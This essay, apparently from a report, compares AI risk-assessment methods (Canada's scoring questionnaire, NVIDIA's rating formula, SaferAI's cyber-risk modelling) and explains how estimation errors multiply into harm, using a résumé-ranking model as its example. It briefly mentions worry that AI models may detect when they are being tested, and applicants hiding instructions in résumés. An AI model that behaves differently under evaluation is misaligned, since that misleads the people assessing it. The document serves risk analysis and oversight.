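Questions about data and impact account for 107 of the 169 points, or 63 percent. The score therefore depends much more on the data a department uses and the effects on people than on how the algorithm works. The single question about the kind of decision is worth up to 8 points, more than twice the average for a question about data.

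The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of these. The other 67 are for measures that protect data quality, fair procedure and privacy. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from its raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level:

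- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 percent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 percent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 percent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 percent or more

Suppose a department wants to use the résumé-ranking model to sort applications for a training programme, and the project's raw impact score is 95. That is 56.2 percent of 169, which puts the project in Level III. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction and the project stays in Level III. With 62 points, the department deducts 15 percent, which lowers the score to 80.75, or 47.8 percent of 169, and moves the project to Level II.

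That one point matters because the level determines what kind of peer review the department needs and how far people must be involved in the decisions. If the department earns one more point for, say, its audit trail, applicants could get less human review of their cases. Extra mitigation points change the score only if they cross a threshold. A department with no mitigation points gets the same score as one with 61, and a department with 62 gets the same score as one with 77. If the raw score is 110, even full marks for mitigation leave the project in Level III.

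The deduction also applies to the whole score, whatever the safeguards protect against. A department that earns its mitigation points with privacy measures and good records also takes 15 percent off the points it received for harm to people's health or income. A department that consulted nobody could still get the full deduction, because the other 67 mitigation points are more than enough to reach the threshold.

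Adding the scores is a further weakness, because low scores in some areas can offset a very high score in another. A system with all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31 percent, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score zero in every other area, but the problem also affects realistic cases. A system with no points for data can score at most 114, or 67 percent, so it cannot reach Level IV, however much harm its decisions could do. Scores may also be too low when departments don't know an answer, because the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option.

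The method still has advantages. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and departments must publish their final results, so an outsider can see which area produced the score. A department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before the system goes into use, so it can notice if it has built something riskier than it planned. If it later adopts the safeguards that its level requires, the level stays the same until it completes a new assessment. This prevents the department from arguing that it no longer needs the safeguards because it has adopted them.

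The Secretariat developed the tool from existing good practice and consultation with public bodies, academics and civil society. Its weights therefore reflect a judgement about what matters in government decisions, and they are a poor fit for a developer whose main worry is that strangers will misuse its model.

### Multiplying ratings

NVIDIA's method is meant for developers. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company assesses its models under a policy that applies from August 2025. NVIDIA was not developing any of the most advanced models at the time, but it wanted a process that would cover them.

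The company first does a quick screening, rating a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5. The highest of the three ratings becomes the model's overall rating. Software that recognises objects on shop shelves could rate 1, whereas similar software that recognises surgical instruments would rate 3, because healthcare is a riskier setting. For autonomy, a model that only answers requests rates 1, and an agent that acts without a user's approval rates 5.

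A general-purpose language model rates 5, even though its intended use rates low, because nobody can define all its capabilities in advance. At that rating, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment. For a model rated 1 or 2, engineers only document the test results.

Taking the highest rating avoids the main problem with adding points, because a harmless answer cannot offset a worrying one. But it ignores every rating below the highest. A military model with limited capabilities and no autonomy is rated 4, the same as one that identifies people by their faces and acts on its own under human oversight. Most safeguards don't change the rating either. NVIDIA lowers it only if engineers test the model for a well-defined use and then technically restrict it to that use.

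The detailed assessment gives each hazard, meaning each way the model could cause harm, a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Simkin and colleagues treat frequency as the likelihood, the first bracket as the severity and the second as "observability". The numbers in the second bracket are reversed relative to their names, so a hazard scores higher if it is harder to detect or predict.

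| Factor | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Suppose NVIDIA's engineers used this table for a model that ranks older applicants too low. They might rate the hazard's frequency as medium (3). They rate its duration as permanent (2) because the bias lasts until someone changes the model, and its onset as gradual (0.5) because the harm builds up over many vacancies. They consider the bias hard to detect (1) and uniform across occupations (1). The score is 3 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1), or 15.

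Another team could rate the same bias differently. They might call the onset instantaneous (2) because each rejection takes effect at once. They might also call the bias a latent fault (2) because nothing looks wrong until someone compares the rankings of older and younger applicants. Their score would be 3 × 4 × 3, or 36. Both teams have sensible reasons and agree on every fact about the model.

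The predictability rating can also change the score substantially. The first team's score would rise from 15 to 22.5 if it found that the bias appeared at random, and fall to 11.25 if it found the bias only in rankings for accountants. Counting a random hazard as worse makes sense because an employer can watch the accounting vacancies closely but cannot guard against a bias that might turn up anywhere.

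The method handles safeguards better than the Canadian questionnaire because engineers have to say which factor each safeguard changes. In Simkin and colleagues' example, a model that could spread disinformation starts with a risk score of 49. NVIDIA would block harmful prompts to reduce the frequency, limit how fast people can use the model to slow the onset, and add hidden watermarks to make the output easier to detect. With these safeguards, the residual risk is 5.

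No combination of the ratings in the table gives the example's starting score of 49. The nearest possible score is 48. With those three safeguards, a team could get from 48 to 5 only by claiming that blocking prompts cuts the frequency rating from the highest to the lowest. Simkin and colleagues present the example as a template, so the mismatch may be harmless. But a reader who sees a fall from 49 to 5 should ask for the ratings behind both scores and the test results that justify the change in frequency.

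A more basic problem is that the severity bracket measures how quickly a harm arrives and how long it lasts, but not how bad it is. A death and the loss of someone's holiday photographs are both instantaneous and permanent, so both get the maximum of 4. The formula also has no term for the number of people harmed. A bias that affects fifty applicants gets the same score as one that affects five million, unless the team allows for the difference in another rating.

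Like the UK government's scale, the frequency ratings also hide large differences in likelihood, since a high-probability hazard gets only four times the rating of a very low-probability one. The scores therefore only rank concerns, so a score of 36 does not mean 2.4 times the danger of a score of 15.

Simkin and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They write that because people perceive risk differently, the exact score for a single risk means little, and the useful information is how risks compare across models. That defence is fair if every team rates hazards in the same way. If one team would score a biased model 15 and another would score the same model 36, comparing their models is not very useful either.

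Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raised a similar objection to NVIDIA's safety policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve AI companies' policies. They praised NVIDIA for breaking down severity and including observability, and gave it half marks for setting priorities among risks, but they could not tell how it arrives at each factor's rating. They wanted the company to work out, step by step, how a hazard would lead to harm, and to derive the ratings from that.

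They also found no statement of how much risk NVIDIA would accept. The company already scores risks before and after safeguards, so it would only need to name the highest acceptable residual score. Without that limit, an engineer who reduces a score from 48 to 5 has shown an improvement but cannot tell whether 5 is low enough.

The reviewers' assessment is inconsistent. Their summary lists a robust method of risk modelling among NVIDIA's strengths and a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses, and their detailed scores give the company no credit for having a defined method. They also work at SaferAI, which promotes the kind of step-by-step modelling they found missing. The objection about the ratings is still valid, and anyone can confirm it by asking two people to score the same hazard.

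### Modelling scenarios

SaferAI published its alternative in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The result is an estimate of harm in dollars per year, which people can compare with other risks or a legal limit. Aviation has long had such limits. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

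The researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, too many to model, so they keep nine that are realistic, have often happened before and could become worse with AI. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals its files, encrypts them and demands a ransom.

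They then estimate four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They do this first for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then for attackers who use AI. The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
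| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $25.3 million |

No factor rises by more than 60 percent, but the expected harm grows to two and a half times its original size because the increases multiply. Errors in the four factors multiply in the same way. To see which factor matters most, the researchers take the logarithm of each increase and calculate its share of the total. In this example, the higher chance of success accounts for about half of the rise, the extra attackers and attempts for about a fifth each, and the larger damage for a tenth.

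#### From steps to a chance of success

The chance of success is the hardest factor to estimate directly, so the researchers split it into the steps an attacker must complete. They take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, and drop any step whose failure would not stop the attack. In the ransomware scenario without AI, their best guess is a 50 percent chance that attackers manage to run their own code on the company's computers, a 70 percent chance that they then gain administrator rights, and a 90 percent chance that they then collect the files.

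An attacker has to complete every step, so the chances multiply. These three give 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32 percent, and the remaining steps would reduce the overall chance further. If attackers have more than one way to complete a step, the researchers calculate the chance that at least one works. For example, if two independent methods succeed 30 and 20 percent of the time, that chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent.

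The baseline figures come from past incidents, published statistics and expert judgement. This evidence is often limited because attackers publish little about their failures and companies often hide successful attacks. Murray and colleagues give a plausible range of 20 to 90 percent for the 50 percent figure and warn that the source material is weak.

In a test of the review process, one cybersecurity expert received twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and objected to all three. One of the false values was 85 percent for the step that attackers complete half the time, and the expert suggested about 60. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the expert had been warned that some values might be false, and the only comment on one of the three was that the estimates felt "a little high".

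#### Adding the effect of AI

To estimate how much AI helps, the researchers need to link a model's test results to what criminals could do with it. They use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench is based on 40 real security flaws. The researchers ask experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve a particular task but nothing harder, and then to estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model.

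In the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of capability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons as a group and estimated everything again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

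A computer then combines the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual harm. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution whose average is the expected harm. Each calculation uses only one expert's values because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing experts would hide that connection.

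The spread of the distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average damage, not how much the damage would vary between attacks, so the distribution probably underestimates very large losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these losses separately.

#### What the nine scenarios showed

Estimating one scenario took human experts weeks, so the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce the estimates for all nine. The model answered as five imaginary experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. The increase was largest for email fraud by amateurs, because AI can research victims and write convincing personal messages. The researchers also estimated the harm from a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and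 found a further rise. AI has advanced considerably since autumn 2025, so these higher estimates are now more relevant.

The main cause of the increase in risk varied among the four factors from scenario to scenario. A form that covers only whether AI makes attacks more successful would therefore miss much of the risk, because AI can also increase the number of attackers or the damage they do. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. According to the AI model's explanations, attackers who try more often need more equipment and are more likely to be caught.

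In the other two scenarios, spying by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent reduction came from the model's uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. This removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average.

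The nine human experts checked only the ransomware scenario for small companies. For that scenario, the AI model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the experts' estimate of the increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The results for the other scenarios may therefore be too low as well. The experts were not always reliable either. One gave a value a third the size of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

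Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and see them mainly as a way to find out where people disagree. If one expert thinks AI will double the number of attackers and another thinks it will make no difference, they can debate this and look for evidence. That is much harder if one has written "high" and the other "moderate". Events can also show that a numerical prediction was wrong. If the risk model predicts ten times the damage but police and insurers see no change, the model needs to be revised.

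### Which factors each method includes

The three methods include different facts about a model and its use.

| Factor | Canada's points | NVIDIA's ratings | SaferAI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Part of the system questions | In the screening, not in the 1–64 score | Yes, through benchmark results |
| Access to the model | Only the risk that people exploit the system | Only as a safeguard, such as a limit on use | Assumes that attackers have full access |
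| Number of people | Affects how often to review, not listed as part of the score | No | Number of attackers and successful attacks |
| Autonomy | Whether the system supports or makes the decision | In the screening, not in the 1–64 score | No separate factor |
| Reversibility | Yes, with duration | Partly, through duration | Only as a financial cost |
| Predictability | Partly, such as whether the algorithm keeps learning | Yes | No separate factor |
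| Safeguards | 15 percent off, or nothing | Change the rating of a factor | Developer's safeguards not included, target's defences included |

**Capability** raises risk when a model can do something harmful that people could not easily do before. Developers can test this factor most directly, but a test result is not an estimate of harm. SaferAI's method explicitly links the two, though the link can be loose. For example, the researchers had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they estimated AI's effect on email fraud partly from hacking tests.

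**Access** determines who can use that capability and whether the developer can stop them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how many résumés a customer submits and close the account of an employer who misuses its output. It loses those options once people can download the model. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a downloadable model leaves fewer ways to reduce risk, although they do not think its residual risk is always higher. SaferAI's assumption of full access suits a downloadable model fairly well, but overstates the help attackers get from a model whose safeguards work.

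**The number of people affected** can matter more than any other factor when a general-purpose model harms each person only slightly. The Canadian guidance recommends more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, but it does not list the number of people as a factor in the score. NVIDIA's formula also omits it. Developers who use either method should therefore record the expected number of users and affected people beside the score.

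**Autonomy** affects how much harm happens before anyone can intervene. If the résumé model only suggests a ranking, a recruiter may notice that it has placed every applicant over fifty at the bottom, but if it sends rejection letters itself, the pattern may go unnoticed until an applicant's lawyer finds it. Since NVIDIA rates autonomy only in the screening, two models with different degrees of autonomy could get the same score for this hazard, unless the engineers account for the difference when they rate speed of onset or detectability.

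**Reversibility** is easy to overlook when harm is measured in money. An employer can, at some cost, reopen a vacancy and interview people a model wrongly rejected, but nobody can undo the disclosure if the model leaks an applicant's medical history. Canadian departments must report whether an effect can be reversed, while SaferAI's scenarios express losses only in dollars.

**Safeguards** are the hardest factor to include without guessing, because developers seldom have a figure for how well they work. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99 percent of attempts to get around them. Such a figure would make SaferAI's method much more useful to a developer. In the invented example above, if safeguards denied AI to three-quarters of the attackers, expected harm would fall from $25.3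 million only to roughly $14 million, because attackers can still attack without AI.

Changes outside the model can also alter the risk while the developer's test results stay the same. Attackers may become more skilled, or getting around safeguards may take fewer resources. Ten of the twelve companies had almost nothing in their policies about monitoring such changes. For the résumé model, the equivalent would be a sudden rise in the number of employers using it.

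An employer choosing recruitment software will get little help from SaferAI's method as it stands. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for bias or for effects on the labour market, where there is no attacker and no single sequence of steps. The basic calculation could still be useful. Suppose 400 employers each fill 50 vacancies a year with the model's help, each vacancy attracts five qualified older applicants, and each applicant has a 2 percent chance of losing an interview because of the model's bias. That comes to 2,000 lost interviews a year.

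The developer would need employers' help with all these figures, but an employer, a regulator or an applicant would learn far more from "2,000 lost interviews" than from "15 out of 64", and could see which figure to question. They would still need to know whether 2,000 people had each lost one interview or 50 people had each lost 40.

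## How errors in a risk estimate can increase harm

A developer's estimate of 2,000 lost interviews a year could be far off. The 2 percent chance used to calculate it might come from a small test, and the number of employers might be a salesperson's guess. Such an error does harm only when it changes a decision, such as which safeguards to use, which customers to accept or when to release the model.

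### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from the people who make the estimate. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that teams building AI systems have strong reasons to call a risk manageable, since a high rating can delay the release or require the company to pay for more controls. They also describe anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number heard. If an engineer opens a meeting by suggesting a 1 percent chance of unfair ranking, colleagues may debate whether it is 1 or 2 percent without ever considering 10 percent.

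Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the question "how likely is bias?" with questions whose answers people can check, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how often it has occurred before. They list 64 such factors. This makes underestimates easier to detect, although someone still has to decide how much each factor counts. The evidence that optimism causes failures is also weaker than it appears. They cite Amazon's hiring system, which discriminated against women, but do not report what risk Amazon had estimated beforehand.

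Other errors come from untested assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It reports that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

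Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers complete each one half the time. If the steps are unrelated, an attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If a single skill decides all five, an attacker who can do one can do them all, and attacks succeed 50 percent of the time. Treating related steps as unrelated therefore makes the estimate too low. Murray and colleagues reduced this problem by asking experts to estimate how likely each step was to succeed, assuming the attacker had completed the one before. An expert who forgets that condition will still give too low a figure.

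Leaving out scenarios also lowers the total. If a developer adds up the harm from unfair treatment by age and sex but never considers disability, the sum is at best a lower bound. Workshop participants thought many current methods produce such lower bounds.

Tests can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. Evaluators simplify the conditions of most tests to make them repeatable and easy to compare. According to Jackson and colleagues, the results are best at showing whether a capability exists, and poor at showing how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. The workshop's participants also worried that AI models may detect when they are being tested. In the résumé case, a developer might test its model on tidy one-page documents in English, while applicants send scans, tables and translations. If the model processes those less accurately, the applicants who send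 them could face a bias that the test didn't measure.

### When an AI model makes the estimates

A developer that cannot assemble a panel of experts may ask an AI model for estimates instead. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability estimates were within 15 percent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower.

One likely reason is that a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits how far two estimators can differ, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. The human experts also disagreed more among themselves about quantities than about probabilities. The gap matters because the quantities are multiplied together. If an estimator put the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack all 70 percent too low, the expected harm would be 37 times too low even with perfect probabilities.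 That is the extreme case, but smaller gaps also affect the total, as they did in the ransomware scenario.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The probabilities were again close to the human experts', and the counts again diverged. Both models also estimated ransom payments below the level without AI, which made little sense. The wording of the question caused this. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and the payment is $550,000 when they do. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000.

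When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of capability. Opus 4.1's answers also started close but rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level. The mistaken starting point was 70 percent too low, matching the largest gap in Murray and colleagues' comparison. The match may be a coincidence, since Lorenz and Fritz did not check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also misread the question.

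People can misread a form in the same way. The question "What is the chance of an unfair ranking?" could mean the chance for one applicant, for one vacancy or for a whole year, and the three answers could differ greatly.

The human figures are also uncertain. Lorenz and Fritz describe an earlier study in which two panels of human experts estimated how much AI helps people write malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from one panel's by only 5.

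Close agreement within a panel is weak evidence of accuracy, so a developer who asks one model five times and gets five similar answers has learned little about how wrong they could be. In the ransomware exercise, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after exchanging arguments, while the difference between one model and another fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz also had AI models predict test scores that were already known, and the models' ranges contained the right answer in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test.

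### How errors multiply

Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor to the four they multiply: the chance that an attacker gets past the AI model's safeguards. Suppose a developer multiplies estimates of all five and gets $10 million of harm a year. If each estimate is half the true value, which doesn't look like a serious error by itself, the actual harm is 32 times as much (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), or $320 million a year.

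Errors may all point in the same direction when they share a cause, such as a team's desire to release its model. Independent errors partly cancel, but they still leave the estimate too low on average. Suppose each factor is as likely to be too high as too low, and the true value lies between half and twice the estimate about two-thirds of the time. Statisticians often describe such errors with a lognormal distribution, in which doubling is as likely as halving.

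Doubling $10 million adds $10 million, while halving it removes only $5 million. The average is therefore higher than the median, the value that the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. For n independent factors, the ratio is

average ÷ median = exp(nσ² ÷ 2)

where σ is the typical size of the error on a logarithmic scale. For an error of a factor of two, σ is ln 2, or about 0.69. With five factors the ratio is exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

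The developer who multiplied five unbiased best guesses and got $10 million has reported the median harm, but the expected harm is about $33 million. There is roughly a one-in-six chance that the true figure is above $47 million. A regulator checking the estimate against a limit on expected harm would need the $33 million figure, not the $10 million one.

Similarly, in Murray and colleagues' simulation of the human experts' estimates, a few very large values pulled the average rise in risk above the range containing the middle half of the results. A reader who saw only the typical result would have missed these values.

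### When the argument itself is wrong

So far the method has been sound and only the inputs wrong. But the reasoning behind an estimate can fail altogether, and a developer's calculation usually leaves out that possibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters most when the reported risk is very small. If X is the harmful event and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

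P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A form normally reports only P(X|A), the chance of harm if the argument is sound. A reader wants P(X), the chance of harm overall.

Take a developer who reports a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, because tests show that the model cannot help with a crucial step. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that this argument is flawed, perhaps because the testers gave up too early, and that the risk would then be 1 percent. The sum is

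0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199

That is about 1 in 5,000, or twice the reported risk. If the chance of a flaw is 10 percent, the risk is about eleven times what the developer reported.

The same correction hardly affects a large estimate. If the developer reports a 30 percent chance of unfair ranking and there is a 1 percent chance that the argument behind it is flawed, the true figure must lie between 29.7 and 30.7 percent. A flaw can also mean that a risk is lower than reported. But when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate.

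A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not very pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. The impossible starting score in NVIDIA's worked example may be a similar error. The second unknown, the risk if the argument fails, is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what it is.

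Errors can occur in the theory, in the model that applies it to a case, or in the calculation. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left one reaction out of their model, even though they understood the underlying physics well and knew the stakes were high.

Physicists had calculated that a particle collider in New York had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. It ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. People can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit was lower, at less than one in a trillion. The collider had probably been safe all along, but the published argument had not established that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in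 Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing for a chance of error of roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 in the safety assessment of a later collider. With that allowance, the chance of error accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk.

A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk from a flawed argument. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. In the mass-casualty example, the extra risk would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Two teams that run the same test on the same model do not provide this protection, because a flaw in the test would invalidate both results.

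### Why a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Many forms use a few levels of likelihood and severity instead of precise numbers, and a grid called a risk matrix gives the overall risk for each combination. This method can create errors even when every entry is correct.

Suppose one hazard has a 4 percent chance of occurring and the highest impact, 5, while another has a 25 percent chance and an impact of 2. On the UK government's scale, their scores are 5 and 6, so the second hazard ranks higher. If an impact of 5 means 10,000 wrongly rejected applicants and an impact of 2 means 100, the expected numbers of wrongly rejected applicants are 400 for the first hazard and 25 for the second, which makes the first risk sixteen times as large.

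Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the geometry. If risk is likelihood times severity, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve. The curve cuts across the matrix's straight-edged cells, so some hazards in a "higher" cell pose less risk than some in a "lower" one.

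Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than chance. In one example, likelihood and severity each have two levels, and values above 0.5 count as high. Two highs make a high risk, one high makes a medium risk and two lows make a low risk. Worse hazards are rarer in this example, with likelihood always equal to 0.75 minus severity.

| Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Likelihood × severity |
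|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard on this line rated "medium" has a smaller risk than every hazard rated "low". Someone who used the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low hazard was worse would therefore always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

The example is artificial, but severe hazards do tend to be rarer, partly because people work harder to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the effect in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, so the matrix hid large differences, but it ranked hazards in the wrong order only after they added four invented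 ones that fitted the general pattern. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

Better design may help people read a risk matrix, but they still make many wrong decisions. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from a Cambridge group that studied how people understand risk, describes a version whose cells grow larger as the risk rises. People who used it to compare risks answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would have given 9.

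### From a wrong estimate to harm

An underestimate often doesn't change any decisions. If the résumé developer reports a 1.9 percent chance of a lost interview when the true figure is 2 percent, everyone will probably decide the same way. A larger error can change several decisions at once. Even a small error can remove a safeguard if the form uses fixed thresholds, such as Canada's impact levels.

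Suppose the developer reports 0.5 percent, a quarter of the true figure. Employers think the risk is small, so they don't pay recruiters to check the low-ranked résumés. The developer is also reassured and sells to twice as many employers. Nobody reading the form has a reason to look for bias, so finding it takes three years instead of one. The table compares the results using invented figures, with the same 50 vacancies and five qualified older applicants per vacancy as before.

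| | Accurate estimate, 2% | Low estimate, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters check low-ranked résumés | Yes, and correct half the errors | No |
| Employers using the model | 400 | 800 |
| Time until someone finds the bias | 1 year | 3 years |
| Interviews lost by then | 1,000 | 12,000 |

The estimate was four times too low, but the harm grew twelvefold because the error affected three decisions whose effects multiplied. Reduced monitoring may be the worst of the three because it lets the harm continue and deprives the developer of the evidence needed to correct the estimate. An employer that keeps no record of whom the model rejects will report no problems, and the developer could mistake the lack of reports for confirmation of the estimate.

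If 400 employers copy the developer's figure onto their own forms, they all repeat its error, and a regulator could mistake the matching forms for 400 separate findings. If each employer tested the model independently, some would overestimate the bias and others would underestimate it, and at least a few would probably notice something wrong.

*The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can do this copying automatically. The paper examines tools that help small companies show that they comply with several sets of cybersecurity rules. When a user answers one question, two of the tools copy the answer and its supporting document to every related question. In the paper's example, a user states that a risk assessment covers known weaknesses and attaches scan results, and the software fills in three more answers. If the scan covered only one of the product's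 three components, all four answers are wrong.

Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of affected answers as roughly 1 + k(F − 1), where F is the number of sets of rules and k is the average number of related questions in each of the others. With four sets of rules and three related questions in each of the other three, one answer supports ten claims. They analysed the design of these tools, including two of their own, but did not measure how often users make such mistakes. They acknowledge that copying saves small companies a lot of work, but object that nobody has to confirm each copied answer.

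An AI developer's form could spread errors in much the same way. If the software firm copies the developer's estimate and the employer copies the firm's, a reader of the employer's form may not know that the figure came from a test of the model without the firm's instructions. If the developer later corrects the estimate, the old figure will remain on the other two forms until someone updates them.

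### When the estimate is too high

Overestimates also do harm, but it is harder to see. Suppose human recruiters wrongly pass over 3 percent of qualified older applicants and the model would pass over 2 percent. If the developer mistakenly reports 6 percent, 400 employers may keep their old methods. If those employers receive 100,000 such applicants a year, about 1,000 more of them will miss interviews each year than if the employers had used the model. These applicants will not know this, and because nobody uses the model, there will be no record showing that the estimate was too high.

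An overestimate can also draw attention away from larger risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, well-publicised failure compared with common but less memorable problems. After a news story about applicants who hide instructions in their résumés, a developer might spend months on that trick and not test how the model treats career gaps.

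Saeri and colleagues note that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists' probabilities may be less accurate than those of people with a good forecasting record. The surveyed experts' high figures for catastrophe could therefore be overestimates, but nobody can yet check them, so they could also be too low.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend setting limits with a margin of safety and erring towards safety when data are scarce. This makes sense for irreversible harms such as a mass-casualty attack, because a company can still release a delayed model later. The argument is weaker for hiring, where too much caution and too little both cause people to lose interviews. A developer that adds a margin should do so openly and only once, when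 it compares the estimate with a limit. If it doubles each of five factors without saying so and then multiplies them together, it will overstate the risk by a factor of 32.

### Whether a crude estimate beats none

Even though a risk estimate can go wrong in many ways, the usual argument for giving one is that somebody has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues this on the grounds that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. For example, an employer who refuses to estimate the model's bias still has to rank the applicants.

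Simple scoring models can outperform intuition if people check the models' predictions against reality, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). An employer could check a hiring model within months by comparing its rankings with those of recruiters who had not seen them. For catastrophic risks, there is hardly anything to check predictions against. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood risk, where researchers can test a model against records of past floods.

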